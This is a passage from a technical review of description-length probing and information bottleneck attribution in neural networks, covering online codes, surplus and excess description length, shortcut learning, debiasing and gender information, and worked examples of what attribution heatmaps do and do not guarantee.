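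The critique is stronger empirically, and it also applies to control tasks. Random tags are easy to predict on test items only because the same words occur in training. If the test contained only new words, accuracy on random tags would drop to chance, so accuracy would separate the two tasks. Codelengths don't require this filtering, but repetition affects them too. When words recur, a probe that memorises each word's usual tag can encode later blocks in fewer bits. This helps explain why the real tags still compress about 30-fold at layer 0, which has no access to context.

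Description length therefore still has an advantage in measuring how much data or how large a probe a task needs, but it is not the only way to expose memorisation. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their claim to large standard datasets and do not present it as a general case against description-length probing.

### Dependence on the amount of data

A codelength depends on the dataset as well as the representation. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that adding data can reverse the ranking of two representations. In one of their examples, the label is the parity of certain input bits, meaning whether an odd number of them equal 1. One representation is the label with random errors. The other is the raw d-bit input, from which a probe can learn the exact rule after slightly more than d examples.

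Suppose 10% of the noisy labels are wrong and d is 50. Encoding the labels from the noisy representation takes 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. Encoding them from the raw input takes 1 bit per label for about the first 50 labels and almost nothing after that. The noisy representation therefore gives the shorter code only when there are fewer than about 110 labels.

Whitney and colleagues found such a reversal in ELMo, using Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task. With 461 labels, layer 0 gave the shortest code, at about 1,280 bits compared with 1,460 for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 gave the shortest code, at about 76,000 bits compared with 133,000 for layer 0. A researcher with only a few hundred labels would have concluded that context doesn't help.

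The total also grows without limit if the labels are not perfectly predictable. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose *surplus description length*, which counts only the bits above a chosen target ε:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss on a new label after training on i examples, and the sum runs until the loss reaches the target. In the example with 1,000 labels, a target of 0.3 bits gives a surplus of 70 + 30 + 20 = 120 bits. The last block adds nothing because its loss is already below the target. With a target of 0.1 bits, the sum is 290 bits after all 1,000 labels, but the probe has not yet reached the target, so the analyst can report only that the surplus exceeds 290 bits.

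For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues set the target at 0.14 bits per label. With 461 labels, none of the layers reached it, so the method gave only lower bounds. With the full dataset, the surplus was about 4,000 bits for layer 1 and 10,200 for layer 2, while layer 0 still had not reached the target after 59,000 bits. Once a layer reaches the target, more data doesn't change its surplus much. But the analyst has to choose the target, and that choice can change the rankings.

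### Dependence on the probe

The online code also depends on the order of the data and on training details such as the learning rate. An ideal Bayesian learner would avoid the dependence on order. Such a learner starts with a prior over probes and updates it after every label. Its online codelength is the negative logarithm of the *evidence*, the probability that the prior assigned to all the labels together:

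−log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The left side is the same for every order of the examples. The variational code length is an upper bound on this quantity when the prior is the same. The two codes therefore approximate the same quantity in different ways, which may be why they agree so well on ELMo.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) approximates the evidence. For each representation, it searches linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, along with different strengths of regularisation, and picks the combination with the highest evidence. Choosing the architecture this way hides little of the probe's complexity, because describing a choice among three options takes only 1.6 bits, which hardly matters for a dataset with thousands of labels.

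Across 28 tasks, the best probe varied with the task and the representation. For tasks on words and pairs of words, it was usually nonlinear unless the representation was random. For two tasks that involved understanding whole passages, linear probes were best, but the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes may just have been predicting the most common answer. Choosing a linear probe for its simplicity, as is common, can therefore put a representation at a disadvantage.

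Immer and colleagues never found more evidence for a random representation than for a trained one. But their random baseline was easier to beat than Voita and Titov's, because they drew a new vector for every occurrence of a word. Those vectors carried no information, unlike the vectors of a network with random weights. They also confirmed that BERT isn't always easier to learn from than fastText. There was more evidence for fastText's word vectors on verb tense, and in Turkish they did better on every word-level task. Immer and colleagues suggest that this is because fastText builds its vectors from parts of words, which suits a language that expresses grammar through chains of suffixes.

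### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies the online code to a whole language model during fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The goal is to find out whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Accuracy may rise in either case, but the distinction matters because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already latent.

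Their measure compares the cost of the training labels, each encoded before the model trains on it, with the cost of the same number of new labels under the final model:

EDL = Σ L(before training on example i) − n × L(final model on new data)

In the example with 1,000 labels, if the final loss on new data is 0.2 bits per label, the excess description length is 390 − 200 = 190 bits. Unlike surplus description length, it doesn't require a target or unlimited data. It is never larger than the surplus measured against the best achievable loss.

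Using new data matters when a model memorises. Suppose the 1,000 labels are coin flips. A large probe may memorise them all, so its final loss on those labels is close to zero, and Voita and Titov's subtraction would attribute about 1,000 bits to learning. On new coin flips, even the best predictor needs 1 bit per label. If the final model predicts even odds for them, the excess description length is zero, because the model has learned nothing that generalises. Excess description length can also be negative if training makes predictions on new data worse.

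Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits an ability, because most of the improvement comes from the first examples. When fine-tuning teaches an ability, the excess per example may rise at first, because the model has to see many parts of the task before it can generalise. They also point out that a single example can identify which of many rules applies. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule.

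*Bits That Count* tests this on several model families and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained and a fully fine-tuned model. Learning the format of an answer can make the curves harder to tell apart, because a model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" before it gets any better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits of the answer itself.

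Excess description length measures what a model gains from training rather than what a frozen representation holds. It also averages over inputs, so it is insensitive to rare ones. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the expected loss by only about πΔ bits per example. Over 10,000 examples, a rule that saves one bit on one input in 1,000 saves 10 bits in total, while an improvement of 0.05 bits on every input saves 500. If losses on individual test examples have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the total over a test set of 10,000 has a standard error of 50 bits, which is too large to detect the rare rule's 10-bit saving. To detect it, a researcher would have to suspect which inputs the rule applies to and measure the codelength on those inputs separately.

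## Does a short description length show that a model uses a feature?

As the toy network showed, no measurement on a representation alone, including a probe's codelength, can prove that a model uses a feature. Codelength might still predict use fairly well, because training may tend to build on whichever features are easiest to extract. Three studies in 2021 and 2022 tested this by comparing description lengths with the behaviour of language models, and later work has made similar comparisons on other models and tasks.

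### Forecasting which feature a model will learn

A fine-tuned language model may rely on a shortcut even when its representations contain a more reliable feature. One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, BERT labels "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

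Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that which feature a model adopts depends on how easily it can extract each feature before fine-tuning and how much evidence the training data give against the shortcut. They built tasks with two yes-or-no features. The *target* feature always determines the label. The *spurious* feature, the shortcut, usually accompanies the target in training but sometimes occurs without it, and the label is then "no". The share of these counterexamples in the training data measures the evidence against the shortcut. A trained model that still relies on the spurious feature will make errors on new counterexamples.

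They measured extractability with the online code and compared the two features by a ratio of codelengths:

relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. They trained the whole network to detect each feature, whereas Voita and Titov kept the model frozen. Their codelengths therefore describe how quickly a pretrained model learns to detect a feature, which differs slightly from what a probe can extract from a fixed representation.

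In the first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode for 200,000 sequences. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which took 0.3 kilobits, the network learned the right rule from only 200 counterexamples among the 200,000 training sequences. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. Sending those labels without a model would have taken only 200 kilobits. The online code was longer because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and predicted the next blocks badly.

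The second experiment trained pretrained language models to classify template-generated sentences as grammatical or not, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For a recurrent network using GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, it was −0.58. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. In most cases, relative extractability predicted that share better than either codelength alone. When the target was clearly easier to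 extract, models did not rely on the spurious feature even without counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues note that they have not established a causal relationship. Both sides of the correlation also involve training the same model on the same kind of sentence, so the result partly shows that one measure of learning speed predicts another. More importantly, the two codelengths come from the model before fine-tuning, so they can only help predict which feature it will use afterward. The same pair of values can precede either outcome, depending on how many counterexamples the training data contain. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when trained on it in isolation, yet with few counterexamples they often adopted the shortcut instead. A researcher still has to test the fine-tuned model to find out which feature it uses.

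### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured description lengths after fine-tuning to study *debiasing*, which here means training a model in a way that discourages known shortcuts. They used MNLI, a similar dataset called SNLI, and FEVER, in which a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In FEVER, negation is associated with refuted claims. In SNLI and MNLI, hypotheses that contain words such as "no" or "never" tend to be labelled "contradiction", and hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise tend to be labelled "entailment". *UNMASK* (2026) has since tested MNLI classifiers causally and found that they rely on word overlap, with average effects of 11 to 15 percentage points on the predicted probability.

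The debiasing methods all use a weak model that learns little more than the shortcut. One method gives less weight to training examples that the weak model gets right. Another multiplies the predictions of the weak model and the main model during training, so that repeating the shortcut in the main model does little to improve the combined predictions. A third lowers a teacher model's confidence on examples where the shortcut works, then trains the main model to imitate the teacher.

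Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut feature itself, for example whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They report *compression*, the length of the uncompressed labels divided by the length of the online code. They balanced the probing datasets, so a compression of 4 means 0.25 bits per label. They measured behaviour on pairs from the HANS challenge set in which the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The table gives their results for MNLI. In the subsequence task, the hypothesis repeats words of the premise in the same order.

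| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy on HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Eight debiased models | 3.6–4.9 | 53.2–75.3% | 3.9–4.7 | 13.2–57.6% |

All eight debiased models did better where the overlap shortcut fails, yet overlap was easier to extract from all eight. If a short description length showed that a model uses a feature, these results would mean that debiasing had made the models rely more on overlap, but overlap led them to wrong answers less often.

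A network can represent a feature better while its answers depend on it less, as a small example shows. Let e be +1 if the meaning of two sentences supports entailment and −1 if it doesn't, and let o be +1 if their words overlap and −1 if they don't, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose a network has a single activation a = e + o and answers according to its value. Its answers then depend on overlap, because changing o changes a. But a carries only 0.5 bits about overlap, because half the time it is 0, which doesn't reveal o. Now suppose training adds a second activation, b = o, so that later layers can compute a − b = e and answer from that. The representation now carries a full bit about overlap, but changing the overlap in the input no longer changes the answer. Deleting b would make the answer depend on overlap again, so the network still relies on b to cancel the o in a.

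The strongest evidence that debiasing itself raises extractability comes from varying its strength. The method that reweights examples uses the loss

−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, overlap became steadily easier to extract.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Lovering and colleagues cite a figure that about 90% of the overlapping pairs in MNLI are entailments. Suppose the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 for all of them. With γ = 1, each entailment has a weight of 0.1 and each non-entailment 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight and overlap no longer predicts the label. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, so the non-entailments have nine times the total weight of the entailments. Overlap then predicts non-entailment,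 and training rewards a model for detecting it. A model that treated overlap as evidence against entailment would also score well on the HANS pairs, because none of them is an entailment, so higher accuracy on those pairs doesn't prove that a model has stopped using overlap.

The results are less uniform across the other datasets. On SNLI, two of seven debiased models encoded overlap less extractably than the ordinary model (compressions of 4.1 and 4.2 against 4.6) but still did better on HANS. On FEVER, compression for negation rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. A model's gain in robustness correlated positively with its gain in extractability in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other (−0.26). Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so it would have to exceed 0.71 to 0.81, depending on the number of models, to differ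 from zero at the 5% level, and none of the seven does. The evidence that debiasing often makes a bias more extractable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the most robust models encode it most extractably.

Mendelson and Belinkov also checked nine linguistic properties unrelated to the shortcuts, such as verb tense and the number of the subject. Debiasing hardly changed how extractable these were, so the effect was mostly specific to the biases. On MNLI, negation became more extractable in some models that did not improve on the hard test examples, which suggests that extractability can rise without improving behaviour.

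Researchers have continued to use the compression score to evaluate debiasing, for example in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022). A lower score shows that a bias has become harder to extract, but on its own it is only weak evidence that the model relies on the bias less.

### Gender information and superficial debiasing

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, viewed the measure more favourably. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Many occupations in the training data have far more men than women, or the reverse, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. To counter this, they changed the training data. *Scrubbing* removes first names and words such as "she" or "husband". *Subsampling* drops biographies until each occupation has equal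 numbers of women and men, and *oversampling* repeats biographies to reach the same balance.

To measure bias in the answers, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men that the model classified correctly in each occupation, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. A correlation near zero means that the errors don't follow the gender balance of occupations. They measured bias in the representations with the compression of gender labels and with CEAT, a version of a standard embedding test that measures, for example, whether men's names lie closer to career words than women's names do.

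They then froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced data.

| Training data | Compression of gender | CEAT | Bias in answers | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

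Before the last layer was replaced, compression was a poor guide to behaviour. The scrubbed model had by far the lowest compression but was almost as biased as the original, while the subsampled model was much less biased than the original with only slightly lower compression. Most of the subsampled model's bias returned after retraining, so its improvement was superficial. Across all the models, compression explained 5% of the variation in this measure of bias before retraining and 30% afterwards. For the summed sizes of the gaps, the figure rose from 5% to 45%. CEAT explained no more than 5% in any of these cases. Most other measures of bias showed the same pattern, but for the sum of gaps in false positives, the share explained by compression fell from 35% to 5%.

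As in the work of Lovering and colleagues, extractability was better at predicting what a newly trained classifier would do than at describing the existing one. Such predictions are useful to someone who wants to reuse a debiased model for another task.

Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues separates extractability from use more clearly. They trained only a linear classification layer on top of pretrained RoBERTa, using subsampled data. RoBERTa's weights did not change, so gender stayed as extractable as before, with a compression of 10.12, but the bias in the answers was only 0.15. The layer had learned to classify occupations without depending much on gender, even though gender was very easy to extract.

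The measure did better on coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person. The researchers measured the gap between each model's performance on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and on sentences that contradict them. Compression explained 82% of the variation in this gap, and CEAT explained 25%. But the models fall into two groups. Those whose training data included copies of sentences with male entities replaced by female ones had compressions of about 1.5 and gaps of about 2.4 points. The rest had compressions of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7 points. The 82% may therefore mostly reflect the contrast between these two ways of training.

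The comparison with CEAT also favours compression, because the probe, unlike CEAT, used the same texts as the tests of behaviour. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one reason for compression's success.

### Why the two debiasing results differ

Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing usually made a bias more extractable, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that it only sometimes did. Orgad and colleagues point out that they studied a social bias rather than accidental patterns in a dataset, but they don't settle why the results differ.

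One likely factor is how each method changes the training data. Scrubbing removes the cue from the text, so a model has less chance to learn it. The methods that Mendelson and Belinkov tested leave the cue in place and change how much each example counts, which can make detecting the cue useful in training.

Another factor is how useful the feature is for the task. Comparing two sentences involves matching their words, and negation changes what a sentence means, so representing both overlap and negation should help a model do the task well. Gender is of little legitimate use for recognising an occupation. This explanation is consistent with the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the compression of overlap from 1.9 to 3.2 and lowered that of gender in biographies from 10.12 to 4.12. Neither factor explains why oversampling doubled the compression of gender compared with ordinary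 fine-tuning. The two studies cannot separate these factors, because neither study applied both kinds of debiasing to the same feature.

Later work shows that debiasing can also make gender more extractable, so the type of bias is not the whole explanation. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) debiased BERT by increasing dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. BERT's scores improved slightly on all three bias benchmarks, but the compression of gender in its last layer rose from 23.5 to 24.6.

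They also compared two ways of using training text with altered gender terms in a larger version of BERT. Using it from the start of training cut compression from 23.1 to 12.0, while applying it to the finished model cut compression only to 20.3. Yet the two models scored almost the same on two of the three benchmarks (84.3 and 84.6 on one, 70.6 and 69.1 on the other). Models with similar outputs can therefore have very different description lengths. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned models to predict occupations, gender often became harder to extract than from a network with random weights. They suggest that much of the bias remaining in such models may come from the classification layer, which would fit the earlier experiment with frozen RoBERTa.

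The relationship also depends on the inputs. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez et al., 2024) compared 24 document-retrieval models that differed only in their random seeds. How easily gender could be extracted from their representations did not predict their performance on large general benchmarks. It did predict their performance on questions that require gender, such as one about the first foreign-born first lady, but not on comparable questions that don't. An average over a broad benchmark can hide a feature's role if only a few inputs require it. Extractability did not explain why the models did better on questions about one gender than the other, since removing gender information from the representations did not eliminate the gap.

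### Coding the model's answers instead of the true labels

All these description lengths count the bits needed to encode a property of the input, which a probe may predict well even if the model ignores it. We can instead encode the model's own behaviour. Alice and Bob share some measurements taken from the model, and Alice sends Bob the model's answers rather than the true labels. If the measurements shorten the message, they carry information about what the model does.

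In the toy network that outputs "circle" or "square", colour labels take almost no bits to send once a probe has learned to read the colour number. If Alice sends the network's answers instead, the colour number doesn't reduce the number of bits needed, which is the right result, since the network doesn't use colour.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, apply this idea to explanations that score the importance of each input word. They first ask a language model a question without any context, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. They then add a passage containing a false answer, such as Ankara. They label the example "context" if the model answers "Ankara" and "memory" if it gives its original answer. In other tests, they give the model two passages and label the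 example by which one supplied the answer.

The probe receives only the five highest importance scores among the words of the passage, or of each passage if there are two. It starts with a tenth of the examples and codes the remaining labels online, in batches of ten. The result is an average number of bits per answer, and a low number means the explanation helps predict which source the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same probe.

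Sun and colleagues tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Two methods gave the most informative scores. One removes each word in turn and measures the effect on the answer. The other, MechLight, shows which words receive the most attention from one selected attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. With one contradictory passage, the word-removal scores reduced uncertainty about the source by about 20%, and the MechLight scores by about 17%. With two passages, the reductions were about 18% for word removal and 25% for MechLight. Two widely used alternatives, one based on gradients and the other on attention in the last layer, were much less informative.

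These percentages probably overstate how informative the scores are. They come from a separate mutual information estimate that uses each example's five nearest neighbours. The formula, as Sun and colleagues describe it, would average about 17% even for random, evenly split labels, because five neighbours often agree by chance. The codelengths avoid this problem, since the probe predicts each label before training on it, and they ranked the methods similarly. But they also depend on how often each source occurs. If a model answers from the passage nine times in ten, its labels take only 0.47 bits each even without any explanation, so codelengths are comparable only between methods tested on the same answers.

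Encoding the network's answers ties the bit count to its behaviour, but the count still depends only on which measurements and answers occur together. As in the toy network, the answers can carry information about a feature that doesn't affect them. They can also carry no information about a feature that the network uses only in combination with another.

MechLight selects a head that favours the passage's answer when the model answered from the passage, and one that favours the remembered answer when the model answered from memory. The choice of head therefore depends on the label that the probe has to predict, and the probe may be able to predict the label from the scores for that reason alone. This matters less if the aim is to help users understand an answer they can already see, but it weakens any inference from the scores to the model's internal workings.

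The best evidence in this experiment that a model used the passage comes from comparing its answers with and without the passage, not from the codelength. Removing the passage is a causal intervention on the input.

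## How does information bottleneck attribution work, and what does it guarantee?

Removing a passage from a prompt shows whether an answer depends on the passage as a whole. Information bottleneck attribution removes information in smaller amounts, by mixing noise into one layer. Its bit count is based on an intervention, because the noise changes the activations. The method adds less noise to an activation if losing that activation would make the prediction worse.

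### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted to compress a signal while keeping only its relevant part. Rate-distortion theory requires the analyst to say in advance which errors matter, and for speech nobody knows exactly which components of the sound a listener perceives. They proposed defining relevance through a second variable instead. If X is a recording and Y its transcript, a good compressed version Z keeps much information about Y and little about X. The objective is to maximise

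I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where β is the price of each bit that Z keeps about the input. Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term, so in their notation a larger β keeps more detail. In the attribution literature a larger β keeps less.

In the toy network, let Y be the network's answer. The score is 1 − β if the bottleneck keeps only shape, 1 − 2β if it keeps both shape and colour, and 0 if it keeps nothing. For any β between 0 and 1, the best bottleneck therefore passes shape and blocks colour.

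### From noise to a heatmap

The original method designs a new code for a whole distribution of inputs. Schulz and colleagues instead put a bottleneck into a finished image classifier to explain its prediction for one image. They choose a layer that still has a spatial layout, so that each activation belongs to a place in the image, and estimate the usual mean and variance of each activation from data. They then replace each activation R with

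Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R. With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise passes. Fading the signal while adding the noise keeps the next layer's input close to its usual scale.

The optimiser adjusts only the mixing weights λ, to minimise

cross-entropy of the correct class + β × information passed

The cross-entropy replaces I(Y; Z) because lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Y; Z). Every λ starts at about 0.993, so almost everything passes at first. The optimiser then takes ten steps, each with ten differently noised copies of the image, so each heatmap takes 100 runs of the model. The method blurs the weights across neighbouring positions because some layers skip positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern. To draw the map, it adds up the information passed by all channels at each position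 and stretches the result to the size of the image. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree receives close to none.

The attribution map shows the information passed at each location, which depends on both the activation and the noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, groups information bottleneck attribution with methods that learn a mask, and incorrectly describes the noise scale at each location as the attribution.

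This procedure is the *per-sample* version. The *readout* version trains a second, small network on the whole training set to predict λ from the classifier's activations at several depths, so it needs no new optimisation for each image. Schulz and colleagues still recommend the per-sample version, which did better in their tests.

Training a network to choose what passes also carries the risk that the selection itself can come to encode the prediction, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examines. For example, a selector could keep the left edge of every cat picture and the right edge of every dog picture, and a classifier trained alongside it could learn to predict the class from which edge was kept. The readout version is less exposed to this risk because its classifier is frozen and never learns such a code.

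### The cost of one activation

Mutual information is an average over inputs, and for a single image the method uses one term of that average. It compares the distribution of Z for this image's activation with a reference distribution, which is the pure noise ε. The charge is the KL divergence between the two. If r is the activation's standardised value, meaning its distance from its mean in standard deviations, the charge is

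½ [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − ln (1 − λ)²] nats

This formula is a special case of one that *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives for a more general reference distribution. For λ = 0.5 and r = 1, it gives ½ (0.25 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.44 nats, or 0.64 bits.

| Weight on the signal (λ) | Standardised value (r) | Cost in bits |
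|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.19 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6.63 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 9.96 |

With equal noise, an activation far from its average receives a higher score in bits than one close to it. A bright spot on the map can therefore mean that the optimiser added little noise to an activation, that the activation was far from its average, or both.

The method's estimate of how much information passes through the bottleneck is an upper bound. Suppose an activation R is Gaussian and λ = 0.5 for every input. The estimate averages 0.64 bits, but the mutual information between R and its noisy version Z is exactly 0.5 bits. The bound is loose because Z has only half the variance of the reference noise. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the mean and variance of Z generally differ from those of R. The bound is also loose because the method treats activations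 as independent. If two such activations always have the same value, the estimate averages 1.28 bits, although together they pass only 0.79 bits.

In the last three rows of the table, the number of bits rises by about 3.3 with each tenfold cut in the noise, and it grows without limit as the noise vanishes. In the unmodified network, λ is 1 everywhere and the formula gives infinity, for the same reason that continuous activations can carry infinite information. A finite count therefore describes the network with noise added at one particular level.

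### What a zero guarantees

If a region is assigned zero bits, every λ in it is zero and the later layers receive only noise from that region. If the noisy network still predicts the right class, it does so without any information from the region. Schulz and colleagues can therefore call the region unnecessary for the prediction, but the unmodified network may still use it.

The second condition, that the prediction survives, is easy to overlook, but without it the zeros in the map guarantee nothing. If β is high enough, the optimiser discards everything, so the map is zero everywhere and the probability of the correct class falls to zero.

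In practice the scores are also never exactly zero, because the method computes λ with a function that approaches 0 but never reaches it. An activation with λ = 0.01 and r = 1 contributes about 0.0002 bits, which looks negligible on a heatmap. But 400,000 such activations, roughly the number in the ResNet-50 layer that Schulz and colleagues used, would add up to 87 bits, and identifying one of the 1,000 classes takes only about 10. So the bound alone doesn't rule out that a large region scoring close to zero lets information about the class through.

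The guarantee also applies to a region of a layer, not a region of the image. Each activation in a middle layer depends on a patch of the image around it, so information about a pixel may reach later layers through neighbouring positions even when the pixel's own position in the layer passes only noise.

### Redundant evidence

A region can score zero even though it would have been enough on its own for the prediction. Suppose two activations, a and b, each respond to a dog in a different part of the picture, and a photograph has a dog in both parts. Both activations have a standardised value of 3, and the later layers output "dog" if the larger one exceeds 1.5.

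The bottleneck can replace b with noise and pass a with λ = 0.75. The noisy version of a then averages 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so it exceeds 1.5 about 99.9% of the time. This uses 5.0 bits. Passing both activations equally, with the same reliability, requires a λ of about 0.69 for each and uses 8.2 bits. The optimiser uses 3.2 fewer bits by keeping one dog's activation and giving the other dog a score of practically zero. Since the two are interchangeable, which one it keeps may depend on the random noise.

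This depends on how the network combines the evidence. If the later layers added a and b and required a total above 3, one activation mixed with noise would reach the threshold at most half the time, so the bottleneck would have to pass both. A zero score for the second dog therefore depends on what the bottleneck kept elsewhere. Schulz and colleagues note that the per-sample version may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class. Redundancy causes a similar problem when ablating one component at a time.

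Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, address this with *Inverse IBA*. A doctor reading a chest X-ray would want to see every sign of disease, and a subset that is enough for the model's prediction may leave some out. Their version swaps the roles of signal and noise when it tests the prediction:

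Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

A high λ now marks information that the method removes. The optimiser maximises the prediction error while marking as little information as possible. In the example with two dogs, removing one dog leaves the answer unchanged, so the optimiser has to mark both.

On one X-ray, the original method marked two lung regions with the highest severity score. The inverse version marked all the regions with that score, plus one with a much lower score. Localisation results were mixed across two datasets. On one, the inverse maps overlapped less than the original maps with the areas experts had outlined (0.088 against 0.114, where 1 is a perfect match). On the other, they overlapped more with the relevant lung regions for all three severity detectors, for example 0.245 against 0.13.

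Khakzar and colleagues describe the inverse version as finding any predictive feature, which is true when the evidence is redundant but not in general. If a network outputs "yes" only when two activations are both high, removing either one changes the output, so the inverse version may mark just one of them. The original version would mark both, because both are needed for a "yes". The original version finds a small set of information that is enough for the prediction, while the inverse version finds a small set whose loss ruins it.

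### Tests on image classifiers

Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with ten baselines on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the *degradation* test, they replaced tiles of the image with a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked tiles in one run and the lowest-ranked in another. If the map is good, the predicted probability falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two curves. In the *bounding-box* test, if the box around the object contained n pixels, they took the n highest-ranked pixels and counted how many lay inside the box.

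| | Per-sample (β = 10/k) | Readout (β = 10/k) | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.565 |
| ResNet-50, degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.490 | 0.555 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.536 | 0.576 |
| ResNet-50, bounding box | 0.620 | 0.484 | 0.468 |
| VGG-16, bounding box | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.441 |

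The per-sample version beat every baseline in five of the six settings, while the readout version did so in only one. The per-sample version's lead in the degradation test is small, and Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method on that test but ran the baselines with the settings their inventors suggested. Its lead in the bounding-box test is much larger, but that test measures whether the map highlights the object, so an accurate map will score badly if the network recognises locomotives by the rails.

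The number of bits depends heavily on β, which Schulz and colleagues express relative to k, the number of activations in the layer. On ResNet-50, the per-sample version passed an average of 0.525 units of information per activation at β = 0.1/k, 0.248 at 1/k and 0.098 at 10/k, while accuracy stayed at 96% or more. There is therefore no single number of bits that the network needs. At 100/k, the average fell to 0.019 and accuracy to 43%.

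These averages are also hard to interpret as absolute amounts. For the starting value of λ, the published figure is 2.5 per activation, but the formula gives about 5 nats. On either scale, 0.098 per activation adds up to tens of thousands of bits for one image, thousands of times more than are needed to identify the class. Most of what the method counts must therefore be details of the activations that add no information about the class, or information that it counts more than once.

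ResNet-50 classified 76% of the images correctly without the bottleneck and 98% with the per-sample bottleneck at β = 10/k. Accuracy rose because the optimiser is given the correct class and can add noise wherever the evidence supports another class. For an image that the original network misclassifies, the map therefore explains a prediction that the original network did not make.

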